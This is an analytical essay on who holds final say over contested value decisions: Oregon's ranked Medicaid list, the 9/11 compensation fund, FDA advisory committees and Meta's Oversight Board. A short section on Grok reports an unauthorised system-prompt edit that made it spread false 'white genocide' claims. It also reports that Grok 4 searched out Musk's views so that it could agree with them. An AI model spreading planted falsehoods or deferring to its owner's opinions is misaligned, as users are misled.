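|---|---|---|
| Acute conjunctivitis, medical therapy | 656 | 358 |
| Acne, medical and surgical treatment | 596 | 392 |
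| Breast reconstruction after mastectomy | 514 | 600 |
| Hepatorenal syndrome (kidney failure caused by liver disease), medical therapy | 166 | 606 |
| Alcoholic cirrhosis, liver transplant | 263 | 690 |

Commission staff estimated that members had moved about a quarter of the pairs. But the congressional evaluation that Terdal submitted found that about 53% of pairs ended up at least 25 lines from where the categories and net benefit had put them, and 24% at least 100 lines away. Some pairs will have shifted because others moved past them. Thirty treatments gained funding through the adjustments and thirty lost it.

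Cost also became a factor again. Of the 25 treatments that cost $100,000 or more, 15 fell by at least 100 lines. By the end, a treatment's place on the list correlated only moderately with its net benefit (0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match) and more strongly with its category (0.85).

Some of the moves were plainly sensible. Many clinicians regard hepatorenal syndrome as untreatable, so there was little reason to fund therapy for it at line 166. But even a reviewer who read every line could easily miss serious conditions if they saw only the short labels. Line 663, below the funding cut-off, covered both ordinary sore throats and gangrene of the tonsils. Line 640, also unfunded, included a hormone disorder that is fatal without treatment and has a cheap, completely effective remedy.

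### The federal refusal

On 3 August 1992, the Secretary of Health and Human Services, Louis Sullivan, refused to approve Oregon's plan. The Americans with Disabilities Act, which bans discrimination against disabled people, had just come into force. Sullivan's department found considerable evidence that the list was based on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a nondisabled person's.

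The department objected first to the telephone survey. It cited research showing that people without a disability systematically underestimate the quality of life of people who have one. The commission had also noticed that respondents who had experienced a problem rated it as less severe than those who had not. Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the list. But the state's own analysis showed that replacing the survey's values with a constant 0.5 would move more than 120 services by at least 30 places, and one by 161.

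The department also objected that the commissioners had considered "quality of life" and "ability to function" when they ranked the categories and moved treatments by hand. It said that both factors favoured people without disabilities, and asked Oregon to redo the list without the survey or these two factors.

The department also singled out two exclusions, life support for extremely premature babies and liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis. Oregon would have paid for transplants for other kinds of cirrhosis, and the department saw no medical reason for the difference. The hand adjustments had caused this problem, because the categories and net benefit had put the transplant at line 263, well within the funded range. The commissioners may have been following public opinion, since people at the community meetings had wanted illnesses related to lifestyle to get low priority. If so, their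 adjustment accurately reflected a public value, but the law forbade it.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992) was milder, concluding that the list as a whole was "not irrational or discriminatory" and seemed acceptable to Oregonians. Yet the department cited the same office as having found bias in the survey. These positions are compatible because the office was judging the finished list, while the department was mainly judging how Oregon had made it.

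Oregon complied by removing all the survey data. According to DiPrete and Coffman, the federal government would now let Oregon consider only whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The August letter, however, allowed any neutral factor that did not take disability into account or particularly exclude disabled people. DiPrete and Coffman say that the commissioners had fewer objective measures, so they relied more on their collective judgement, which they used to reflect many of the values the public had expressed, including in the survey.

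The refusal was meant to keep prejudice out of the list, so this result is odd. Bias is much harder to find in a commissioner than in a survey, because a survey leaves numbers that an outsider can test, as Oregon did by substituting 0.5.

### Did the commission correct the formula or replace the public's values?

The case for correction is strongest for the commission's refusal of the 1990 list. All the members found the list unacceptable, including those who weren't doctors, and almost anyone would object to a list that might fund tooth caps but not emergency appendicitis surgery. The public hadn't endorsed the list either. Interviewers told respondents only that their answers would help the commission "plan future health support programs", and then asked how bad various health problems would be. Somebody could rate acne as fairly unpleasant and still want Medicaid to pay for appendicitis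 first. The commission was rejecting an inference from people's answers rather than the answers themselves.

However, the members could test the list only against their own judgement. The survey, hearings and meetings took place before the first list came out, so they could not show whether the public also found it absurd. People at the meetings had given cost-effective treatments high priority, although some objected to making cost alone the main criterion. The commission nevertheless stopped using a cost-effectiveness formula when it disliked the results.

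The commission also overruled the survey directly in at least one case. Respondents rated having to take prescribed medicine or follow a prescribed diet as a loss of 0.123. The commission set this to zero, partly to avoid counting the underlying illness twice, but also because it didn't consider taking medicine a serious problem. Avoiding double counting is a correction to the formula, but by acting on the second reason the commission replaced the respondents' opinion with its own.

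The hand adjustments are even harder to defend as corrections. The commissioners said they were applying community values, but those values came from meetings full of health workers. The values were also so broad and conflicting that a commissioner could use them to support almost any move. Equity, for example, could justify moving the liver transplant up, and personal responsibility could justify moving it down.

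So the commission probably corrected a real failure in 1990 and then put a good deal of its own opinion into the replacement. The replacement may well have been the better list, but that would show that the commissioners had good judgement, not that they were carrying out the public's wishes. The commission could have tested directly whether the public preferred the new list by showing both lists to a random sample of Oregonians and asking them to choose.

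The ranking was also at risk of capture by doctors. Professional societies with an interest in their own specialties were among those who estimated how well treatments worked, and five of the eleven commissioners were doctors. The evaluation found that practitioners' estimates sometimes disagreed with published studies, which could reflect self-interest or ordinary error. The hand adjustments would have made favouritism easy to hide, because the list would look the same whether acne was moved up 204 lines to help teenagers or to benefit dermatologists.

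### A veto compared with an amendment

The commission and the federal government each rejected a list, but the commission could also write the next one. A Last Judge would have one bit of influence, while choosing any order of 709 treatments takes log₂(709!), or about 5,700 bits. Choosing only which 587 treatments to fund takes about 465 bits. The commissioners did not use all this freedom, but nothing in the procedure limited how much they could use.

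The power to amend has a practical advantage over a veto. If the 1990 list had a few hundred treatments in the wrong place, a commission that could only veto lists would have had to keep rejecting them until a formula happened to place every treatment correctly.

Sullivan's department could only veto the plan, not move a treatment to a different line. However, it gave reasons, which Sullivan described as "a road map" for bringing the plan into line with the law. Oregon followed enough of this advice to change its ranking method, so the department had some power to amend the plan. A sealed judge like Arbital's, giving no reasons, would not have had this influence, but Oregon would have had to guess whether the problem was the survey, the transplants or the whole idea of ranking treatments.

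The fallback also affected who was harmed. After the refusal, Medicaid continued under its old rules, so the people it already covered kept their benefits. The harm fell on poor people without insurance. The state had expected to add about 47,000 of them in the first year and about 120,000 by the fifth. Oregon had hoped to start in July 1992 but didn't get federal authority for the list until 1994.

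The legislature could decide only where on the list funding stopped. OregonLaws' *Prioritized list of health services* records that state law bars other agencies from altering the list, and DiPrete and Coffman confirm that legislators could not change the order either. To stop paying for the treatment at line 300, legislators would also have had to stop paying for the 287 funded treatments below it. This made it hard for them to reward or punish particular groups of patients, but it also prevented any elected body from correcting a particular mistake by the commission.

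### What ends in January 2027

The commission kept adjusting its method, and in 2006 it adopted a new formula that multiplied a weight for each category by scores for a condition's effects, the treatment's effectiveness and the need for it. *Prioritization Methodology*, a state document on this formula, shows that members still made adjustments by hand. DiPrete and Coffman wrote in 2007 that the new order looked very different but would leave virtually the same treatments unfunded. The two methods may both have identified the least useful treatments, or the commissioners may have adjusted the new list until it matched what they already believed.

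The legislature lost most of its control over the funding line. Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update Project Frequently Asked Questions* says the line has not moved since 2012 because the federal Medicaid agency stopped allowing moves that would reduce benefits. State law now also addresses the objection to the survey by generally forbidding the commission to rely on broad quality-of-life measures when it judges the value of a service (FlawFinder, *Oregon — State Statute*).

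Federal authority for the list itself ends on 1 January 2027, under terms that Oregon accepted in 2022. The Oregon Health Authority (2026), which runs Medicaid in the state, asked the federal agency what this meant. The Authority told legislators in February that, according to the agency's January reply, Oregon can no longer decide coverage by a treatment's "ranked position" relative to the funding line.

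Hathi and Sandoe (2026) told legislators in *The Prioritized List of Health Services and the Benefit Update Project (BUP)* that the federal agency would let Oregon keep using the list's clinical criteria to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary. The state plans to keep the pairs of conditions and treatments, but without ranks, and to continue the commission's public reviews of the evidence. The commission, now called the Health Evidence Review Commission, has thirteen volunteer members.

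The Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update Project Workgroup Recommendations* (2025) notes that not every member of the group advising on the change agreed that the list had to be dropped. A bill in the Oregon Legislature would have removed the ranked list from the legal definition of covered services, but it failed in the 2026 session. The health authority said it would make the change anyway.

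*Notice of Intent* (Wilson 2026) set out the state's draft plan in April. By then the list had 641 lines, of which Oregon funded 470. In 2025 the commission had reviewed the unfunded lines to decide which treatments were medically necessary, and Medicaid will start to cover those. The state expects this to raise its payments to the organisations that manage patients' care by only 0.7%, partly because it has had to cover all necessary treatment for people under 21 since 2023. From January, patients will be able to challenge a refusal by Medicaid by arguing that the treatment is necessary, whatever its line number.

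## One person with the final say: the September 11 compensation fund

In September 2001, Congress let one person decide how much to pay for each death and injury from the September 11 attacks, and barred the courts from reviewing his awards. Oregon's commission, by contrast, had eleven members and needed federal permission for its list. The Attorney General chose the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg to run the fund. Feinberg had to answer a question of value that people disagreed about bitterly, though he wasn't aggregating their preferences. He helped write a formula for the awards and could depart from it if he thought the result was wrong.

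### What Congress handed over

The *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001) became law eleven days after the attacks, mainly to keep the airlines from collapsing. It capped the airlines' liability to victims at the amount of their insurance coverage and offered victims a government fund as an alternative to suing. The "special master" who ran the fund could write its rules, hire its staff, decide who was eligible and set the amount of each award. His decisions were "final and not subject to judicial review".

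Congress barred the special master from considering who was to blame or awarding punitive damages. It also required him to decide each claim within 120 days and to subtract what a family received from life insurance, pensions and government benefits. But it set no limit on individual awards or on the total. One family's award therefore never reduced another's, so Feinberg had an easier job than the Oregon commissioners, who had to fit treatments into a budget.

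Feinberg could pick any amount, whereas a Last Judge could only answer yes or no. Each family also had a kind of veto, because it could stay out of the fund and sue.

### A formula for the value of a life

Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, in *Final Report*, describe the formula, which Feinberg and the Justice Department published in December 2001 and made final the following March, after considering 2,687 public comments. For a death, it was:

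award = economic loss + non-economic loss − offsets

Economic loss was what the victim would have earned and shared with the family. The fund usually started from average income between 1998 and 2001, subtracted tax, and projected the rest over an average working life with regular raises. It added benefits such as a pension, subtracted 3% for the risk of unemployment and what the victim would have spent on themselves, and converted the total to its present value. The formula capped annual income at $231,000, and victims who had earned more than that were in the top 2% of Americans.

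Non-economic loss covered pain, suffering and the loss of the person. It was $250,000 for every victim, plus $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependant.

Suppose a victim leaves a husband and two children, and her economic loss is $1.4 million. The non-economic loss is $250,000 plus $100,000 each for the husband and children, or $550,000, which brings the total to $1.95 million. If her husband has received $500,000 in life insurance, the fund pays him $1.45 million. If a colleague who also died had the same pay and the same family but no insurance, the fund pays her family the full $1.95 million. Ignoring premiums, both families end up with the same amount, which looks fair if the purpose is to support them. To the first family, the deduction looks like a penalty for planning ahead, and many families said so.

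Several parts of the formula were moral decisions presented as arithmetic. Men on average work for more years than women and get larger raises, so the fund applied men's figures for both to everybody. It gave every victim the same amount for suffering because Feinberg and the department saw no defensible way to say that one had suffered more than another. The rules also excluded purely psychological injuries and covered injured people only if they had been at one of the sites within 12 hours of the crashes, or 96 hours for rescue workers.

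### Departing from the formula

A family could ask for more by showing "extraordinary circumstances". More than 300 families did so because the victim had cared for somebody with special needs, such as a seriously ill child. The fund raised the non-economic part of 75 awards, for instance when a victim had survived for weeks with burns or when children had lost both parents. Some families' offsets were larger than their losses, so the formula would have paid them nothing. But Feinberg had said that awards below $250,000 would be rare, and no family of a dead victim received less than that.

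Feinberg (2005) writes in *Negotiating the September 11 Victim Compensation Fund of 2001* that projecting the highest earners' incomes could produce awards of ten, twenty or thirty million dollars. He reduced these awards and raised the lowest ones, on the advice of two senators who did not want 15% of the families to receive 85% of the money.

The fund's figures show how far he went. Dividing the total paid in each income band by the number of deaths gives these averages:

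| Victim's yearly income | Deaths | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| Under $25,000 | 180 | $1.07 million |
| $25,000 to $99,999 | 1,591 | $1.52 million |
| $100,000 to $199,999 | 633 | $2.30 million |
| $200,000 to $499,999 | 310 | $3.39 million |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 89 | $4.75 million |
| $1 million or more | 77 | $5.87 million |

The victims in the last row earned at least forty times as much as those in the first, but their families received only about five and a half times as much. Families of victims who earned $200,000 or more made up 17% of the total and received 32% of the money.

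A few families sued in January 2003, arguing among other things that Feinberg had imposed an arbitrary cap on awards. Courts could not review individual awards, but they were willing to consider whether his rules broke the law. An appeals court held that a cap would have been illegal but that he had not imposed one. Still, no death award exceeded $7.1 million, and some families had expected $20 million.

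Feinberg also had to decide things that Congress had never considered. One widow described her husband, a firefighter, as a devoted father to their three children. The next day, a lawyer told Feinberg that the man had two more children with a girlfriend. Feinberg sent one cheque to the widow and a separate one for the girlfriend's two children, and never told the widow about those children. This may have been the kindest choice, but the widow could not challenge it because she did not know he had made it.

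### The hearings and the totals

Families could choose between two routes. On the first, the fund calculated an award, and a family unhappy with it could request a hearing. On the second, the hearing came first and the decision was final. Families of the highest earners chose the second route more often than families of the lowest earners (69% versus 48%).

The hearings were informal, and nobody cross-examined the families. People brought photographs, videos and, in one case, a recording of a wife's last emergency call. The fund held 3,962 hearings, of which Feinberg conducted 931 himself. Three lawyers then determined the final awards, so the "single decider" was a very small office under one person's name. Feinberg and colleagues credit this arrangement with keeping the awards consistent. That is plausible, but nobody gave the same claims to a second office to compare the amounts.

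| | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Claims filed | 2,968 | 4,435 |
| Awards | 2,880 | 2,680 |
| Total paid | $5.996 billion | $1.053 billion |
| Lowest award | $250,000 | $500 |
| Median award | $1.68 million | $109,000 |
| Highest award | $7.1 million | $8.6 million |

The fund paid about $7.05 billion, and its running costs were 1.2% of that. JURIST's *9/11 victim compensation report released; shows success, inequities* (2004) puts the number of possible death claims at 2,973, so 97% of eligible families took part. There is no similar participation rate for the injured. About 40% of their claims ended without an award, because the fund denied them or the claimants dropped them.

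The rules excluded people who faced only a risk of future illness, some of whom later became ill, partly because the law required people to file within two years. Congress reopened the fund in 2011, and it now compensates people whose health the debris and toxic dust may have harmed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)* (2019). These later claims revealed false rejections, which usually stay hidden, although Congress was at least as responsible for those rejections as Feinberg was.

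### Why did families accept one man's decision?

The 97% figure is weaker evidence of legitimacy than it seems. FindLaw warned at the time that the right to sue would be worthless once other people's lawsuits had used up the airlines' insurance. Feinberg told families that they would probably lose in court, and that if they won, it would be ten years later and their lawyers would take 40%. The fund offered an average of $2 million, tax-free, for a death. A widow could think it outrageous for one man to price her husband's life and still sensibly take the money.

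Even so, the families' option to sue instead probably made Feinberg behave better. He needed families to join the fund, so he and his staff held hundreds of meetings, helped people find missing documents, and explained each award. If families had had no alternative, he could have ignored people who distrusted him.

The published rules made this choice meaningful. A family gave up its right to sue once the fund judged its claim substantially complete, before it received an award. Families therefore had to decide based on the procedure rather than the output. They could do this because the fund had published its method with sample calculations, and its staff would estimate an award for anyone who asked.

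Having a named person in charge gave families somebody to argue with. The lawyer Sybil Shainwald (2004) recounts that Charles Wolf, whose wife died in the north tower, ran a website called "Fix the Fund" and described Feinberg as patronising, manipulative and sometimes cruel. Wolf later renamed the site "The Fund is Fixed!" He is only one critic, but an anonymous office probably would not have won him over in the same way.

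Feinberg's term was also short. Claims were due by December 2003, and he finished the job in 33 months, without pay. It is hard to say how much this mattered to families, but it meant he had no salary or permanent position to protect. Temporary powers can last, however. The IBM Center for The Business of Government notes that the reopened fund will take claims until 2090. Feinberg went on to run other funds, and Dorf on Law's *Michael Lewis Doesn't Think To Ask Whether Compensation for Lost Wages Makes Sense* (2019) called him the country's "go-to authority" on dividing up such money.

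Kenneth Feinberg, the fund's special master, worked unpaid but wasn't entirely independent. The government that appointed him wanted to protect the airlines from lawsuits, and each family that joined the fund was one fewer that could sue. He also treated participation as a measure of his success, which gave him a reason to be generous because the Treasury would pay whatever he awarded. Taxpayers bore the cost and had no representative at the hearings. Families might have been much less content if he had been dividing a fixed sum.

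### The critics, and Feinberg's second thoughts

In *The New Airline Stabilization Act*, Sebok (2001) complained that Congress had barely debated the law and argued that a commission should do the special master's job. FindLaw objected that no government body or court clearly oversaw the awards. The Justice Department's inspector general later audited the fund while it was running, but an audit does not let claimants appeal their awards. The organisation Families of September 11 (2002) told the department that the interim rules had "serious deficiencies".

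The journalist Steven Brill told CBS News that the published chart of expected awards angered both wealthy and poor families. The poor families asked how anyone could say that a husband and father was worth a tenth as much as somebody else. If Feinberg had kept the figures secret, there would have been less anger at first, but families would have had to give up their right to sue without knowing what they might get.

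Feinberg came to share some of these doubts. In *Imperfect Calculus for the Value of Lives* (Feinberg, July 2004), he wrote that asking one person to be "both economist and sage" guaranteed that families would feel he had undervalued the victims. He thought the choice between equal and unequal awards was a close call, and suggested sorting families into three or four income groups. By the time of the *Final Report*, he leaned towards paying everybody the same. He admitted that a flat sum would mean much more to a waiter's family than to a banker's, but thought it would be quicker and less divisive. It would also take away most of the special master's power, leaving him to decide only who was eligible.

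He later had a chance to try this. He told the MV Times (2021) that the funds for victims of the Boston Marathon bombing and of the Sandy Hook and Pulse nightclub shootings treated "all lives as equal" and were much less divisive. That may be partly because the money came from private gifts. People who took money from the Boston fund, for example, could still sue.

Feinberg remained proud of the September 11 fund but said in the Harvard Law Today article *Kenneth R. Feinberg* that officials should not replicate it. His main reason was that he believed the fund was justified only as the nation's response to a unique event, not that one person had held too much power. He had never found a good answer for the families of people killed in the Oklahoma City bombing, who asked him where their cheques were.

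### Grok and its owner's opinions

Elon Musk's company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, and two episodes in 2025 raised the question of whose opinions it followed, though nobody has given Musk a formal right to decide what an AI should value.

Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that on 14 May Grok spent several hours making false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. Users saw this happen, but the explanation comes from xAI, which said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), the company said the change had bypassed its review process but did not say who was responsible. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

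If xAI's account is right, someone was briefly able to change how a public AI system behaved without giving a name or a reason. Families who disliked Feinberg's decisions knew that he was responsible for them.

In the July episode, by contrast, Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok 4 searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views before it answers* (The Decoder, 2025) reports similar results from other users, including on abortion and immigration, and notes that Grok had no official instruction to follow Musk's views.

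xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, was that when somebody asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. Knowing that xAI had made it, it then looked for what the company or Musk had said, so that it could agree with them. The searches are well documented, but this account of what caused them is the company's own. If it is correct, Grok had in effect appointed a single decider because nobody had told it whose views to use.

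After the May episode, the company began publishing Grok's system prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company also promised stricter reviews of edits and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In July, it rewrote the prompt to stop Grok from searching for Musk's opinions and published the new version. Publishing the prompts makes it easier for outsiders to notice an edit like the one in May, but it would not have warned them about the July searches, because the prompt contained no instruction to consult Musk. Users discovered those searches by watching what Grok looked up.

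## Expert panels: US drug advisory committees and Meta's Oversight Board

How much an expert panel like Oregon's commission can achieve depends partly on whether anyone has to obey it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, asks committees of outside experts for advice it can ignore. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has promised to obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but not the Board's advice about Meta's rules.

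### How a drug committee reaches a vote

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, examines the two that review opioid painkillers. Each should have 11 core voting members, including one consumer representative. The FDA usually asks the public for nominations and appoints members for up to four years, and it can add temporary members for a single meeting. The Health Secretary and the FDA Commissioner, who receive the committees' advice, can also appoint or remove members themselves.

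Before a meeting, FDA staff and the drug's manufacturer send the committee members their analyses of the evidence. Both then present their case at the meeting, which is normally public, and outsiders may speak. Finally, the members vote on a question the FDA wrote and explain their votes.

The wording of the question matters. The FDA asked its committee whether to delay approving the cancer drug selinexor until a trial had finished. The committee said yes, but the FDA approved the drug before the results came in (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*). *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* raises the concern that a yes-or-no vote can also hide how unsure the members were.

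### How often the FDA follows its advisers

Daval and colleagues studied all 409 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. They could compare 298 votes with what the FDA did next, and the two matched in 262 cases, or 88%. For new drugs, the result depends on how long one waits:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA in line with the vote after one year | FDA in line with the vote by November 2022 |
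|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The totals in the last column are smaller because the authors left out votes that a committee later reversed or repeated.

A negative vote from an FDA advisory committee works more like a delay than a veto. In the first year after a vote, the FDA follows negative votes about as often as positive ones, but it eventually approves a third of the drugs that a committee voted against. Among the drugs it approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

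A delay can be useful, because the company may come back with better evidence. But the FDA usually approved these drugs without consulting the committee again, so the advisers never judged the new evidence. Committees voted a second time on eight drugs. They had rejected six of them the first time but supported all eight the second time, and the FDA approved them all.

The 88% match between the advice and the FDA's decisions does not prove that the advice changes many of them. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the FDA, or may only predict what it would have done anyway. The FDA may also organise a committee in a way that favours the answer it wants.

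The FDA also usually chooses which drugs a committee reviews. An earlier study found that committees had reviewed over half of the new drugs approved in 2010, but only 6% of those approved in 2021. If the FDA avoids consulting committees when it expects to disagree with them, the 88% figure exaggerates their influence. If it consults them only on the hardest cases, where its own staff are undecided, their advice may matter more than the figure implies.

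### Aducanumab

In 2021, the FDA overruled an advisory committee on aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two trials of the same design in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. When Biogen analysed the full data, one trial showed that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22% compared with a placebo, but the other showed no benefit.

The FDA asked its committee in November 2020 whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes, even though the FDA and Biogen had written a joint briefing document that favoured the drug. The members also had a review by an FDA statistician who disagreed with the document.

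In June 2021, the FDA approved the drug on a different basis, using a faster route that accepts a biological sign reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The sign in this case was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The committee had not voted on whether this sign was good enough. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study of 409 meetings.

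Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, then limited its coverage mostly to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. Poor sales don't show whether a drug works, so this is only weak evidence of a false approval. Later drugs that remove amyloid have modestly slowed decline in trials, so the FDA's reasoning about amyloid may have been partly right. Its procedure is harder to defend, because if amyloid removal was going to decide the matter, the FDA could have asked the committee about it and heard the objections before acting.

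The committee could not stop the approval, but its public vote gave Medicare and doctors a reason to distrust the approval. If the members had advised in private, the FDA could have overruled them without the public knowing.

### Members with something to gain

Federal law generally bars committee members from meetings that could affect their own finances, though the FDA can grant a waiver if it needs someone's expertise. For 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers between 2018 and 2025, GAO counted 496 invitations, 15 recusals and one waiver. The waiver went to a member who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The FDA also let members take part in seven cases where someone might reasonably have questioned their impartiality.

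Outsiders can't easily check these decisions. The FDA withdrew its public guidance on financial conflicts in 2019. By March 2026 it had not issued a replacement, though a law had required it to issue such guidance more than 13 years earlier.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) provides the best evidence on whether financial ties affect votes. She analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members from 1997 to 2011. Members without ties had a 52% chance of voting for the company whose product was under review. The chance was 63% for members with ties only to that company, and 84% for those who sat on its advisory board and had no ties to its competitors. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no bias.

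Some of these members may have liked the company's drugs before they advised it. But general enthusiasm for new drugs probably doesn't explain the results, because members who worked with several companies would presumably share it. An attachment to one company fits the results better, whether it formed before or after the company paid them.

The effect on a whole committee is usually small. Suppose two of twelve members have ties only to the sponsor. At Pham-Kanter's rates, they add 2 × (0.63 − 0.52) = 0.22 expected votes in its favour. If both sit on the sponsor's advisory board, they add 0.64. That could decide only a close vote. Peter Lurie and colleagues had similarly found in 2006 that, in meetings from 2001 to 2004, excluding members with conflicts would have made the margins less favourable to the drugs but would not have changed any majority.

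Companies can also reach a committee through people who are supposed to speak for the public. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) argue that the FDA has given less attention to members whose advocacy groups take money from drug companies. Members of the public who speak at meetings don't have to disclose anything. At the meetings GAO reviewed, 109 of 137 presentations included a disclosure, and several speakers said the company had paid for their travel or lodging.

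### Fewer meetings, then a vote on peptides

In April 2025, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary barred company employees from serving as members of the agency's advisory committees wherever the law allowed him to. He said in an FDA announcement that their membership represented "a cozy relationship". On at least the two opioid committees, the industry member already had no vote.

Makary's FDA also chose to use the committees less. The head of its drug centre said that September that he would like to stop holding votes on individual drugs because "I don't think they're needed", as KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* reports. The agency held seven meetings in 2025 and went against three of the votes, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Jefferies put the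 rate of disagreement from 2020 to 2024 at 16%. At that rate, the FDA would disagree with at least three of seven votes about 9% of the time, so the rise may be due to chance.

Makary sometimes consulted other groups, which the FDA called expert panels. He said one of these panels was the basis for asking companies to remove warnings from hormone treatments for menopause. FDA officials told GAO that the law on advisory committees does not cover these panels. An agency that can choose between a committee and a panel can avoid the stricter rules for committees. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, reported that Daval and Kesselheim questioned whether replacing committees with these panels was lawful.

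The White House may also have gained influence. Three FDA officials told STAT that new committee members now needed White House approval, a job that career staff had handled before (*As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). Normal recruitment may therefore no longer protect a committee from political capture.

Advisory committee meetings resumed on 30 April 2026 after a nine-month gap, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. Makary resigned in May, and the acting Commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, restored the routine use of committees.

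One of the first votes, on 23 July, was on whether pharmacies that mix their own medicines should be allowed to sell BPC-157, a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) that people inject for various ailments. FDA staff advised against it. They had found only one trial of its use for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, and only as a conference summary. The 46 people in that trial took the drug as an enema. The committee still voted in favour, by eight to six with one abstention.

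Before the meeting, BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026) had identified seven members with ties to peptide businesses. According to *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026), the yes votes came largely from members who represented or advised telehealth companies. If the FDA had excluded any three of the yes voters, the proposal would have lost six to five. This possible effect is much larger than in the earlier studies because so many members had ties.

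The yes voters also made a serious argument that patients already buy peptides from unregulated suppliers and would be safer getting them from a pharmacy. Nobody can tell from the vote how much this argument influenced them and how much their business interests did. The FDA must still go through a lengthy public process before pharmacies can sell the peptide.

Two other votes that month went in opposite directions. One committee decided that Capricor had not proved the benefit of its treatment for a heart condition linked to Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Fidler, 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). Another supported Replimune's melanoma drug, which the FDA had rejected twice and FDA scientists still doubted (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). So the restored committees were not simply agreeing with FDA staff or with the companies.

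The FDA began a national search for new members in September (FDA, 2026). *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Diamantas then submitted his resignation, effective 4 December, and that Sara Brenner was to replace him as acting Commissioner. She could presumably cut back the meetings again, because whether they are held depends mostly on the habits of whoever runs the agency.

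### A board whose rulings bind

Meta's Oversight Board began work in 2020. Meta, then called Facebook, picked four co-chairs, who helped it pick the other members. The first members included academics, journalists and former politicians. The Board now proposes its own new members, and a group of trustees appoints them. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the Board's code of conduct, but not for a decision that Meta dislikes.

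Meta funds the Board through a trust, into which it put $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back what it has paid when it loses a case, but it can decide whether to pay more when the money runs low. This protects the Board's independence on individual rulings better than its long-term survival. The Board has also changed its structure to include its co-chairs among the managers of the company that runs it, according to its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*.

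A user who disagrees with Meta's decision about a post can appeal to the Board after exhausting the company's own appeals. Meta can also refer cases. Board members choose which user appeals to hear and accept only a tiny fraction. This power to choose cases is an advantage over the drug committees, which normally wait for the FDA to consult them.

A panel of members examines each case and drafts a decision, which needs the support of a majority of the Board. The decision determines whether the post stays up or comes down, and Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. The Board usually adds recommendations about Meta's policies. Meta must respond to these publicly but may reject them.

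A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the Board's orders and its recommendations. Prime Minister Hun Sen had posted a video threatening his political opponents with violence, and Meta left it up. In 2023, the Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts.

The Board has sometimes rejected a penalty but refused to choose its replacement. In 2021, Facebook asked it to review the indefinite suspension of Donald Trump, imposed after the attack on the US Capitol. The Board agreed that Facebook had been right to suspend him, but said that the company's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. It told Facebook to choose a proper penalty within six months, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension. The Board's ruling resembles a veto with reasons, like the federal refusal of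 Oregon's list.

The Board overturned Meta's original decision in 14 of its 20 rulings in 2021 and 9 of its 12 in 2022. It was willing to rule against the company that funded it, but these figures are weak evidence of how often Meta is wrong. The Board picks difficult and important cases, and Meta sometimes admits a mistake as soon as the Board selects a case.

The Oversight Board had made 317 recommendations by the time of its 2024 annual report, and it counts 74% of them as implemented, in progress, or covering work that Meta says it already does. Work that Meta already does shouldn't count as the Board's influence, and work in progress may never be finished. Based on a later report covering the Board's first five years, Social Media Today said that Meta had implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. By Meta's own count, it had answered 326 by December 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025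 Report on the Oversight Board*). One recommendation that Meta adopted was to label content that AI had created or altered. That is a substantial change, but the percentage counts it the same as a minor one.

### Meta changes the rules

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Meta had not asked the Board first, although it could have requested a formal opinion, as it had on COVID-19 misinformation.

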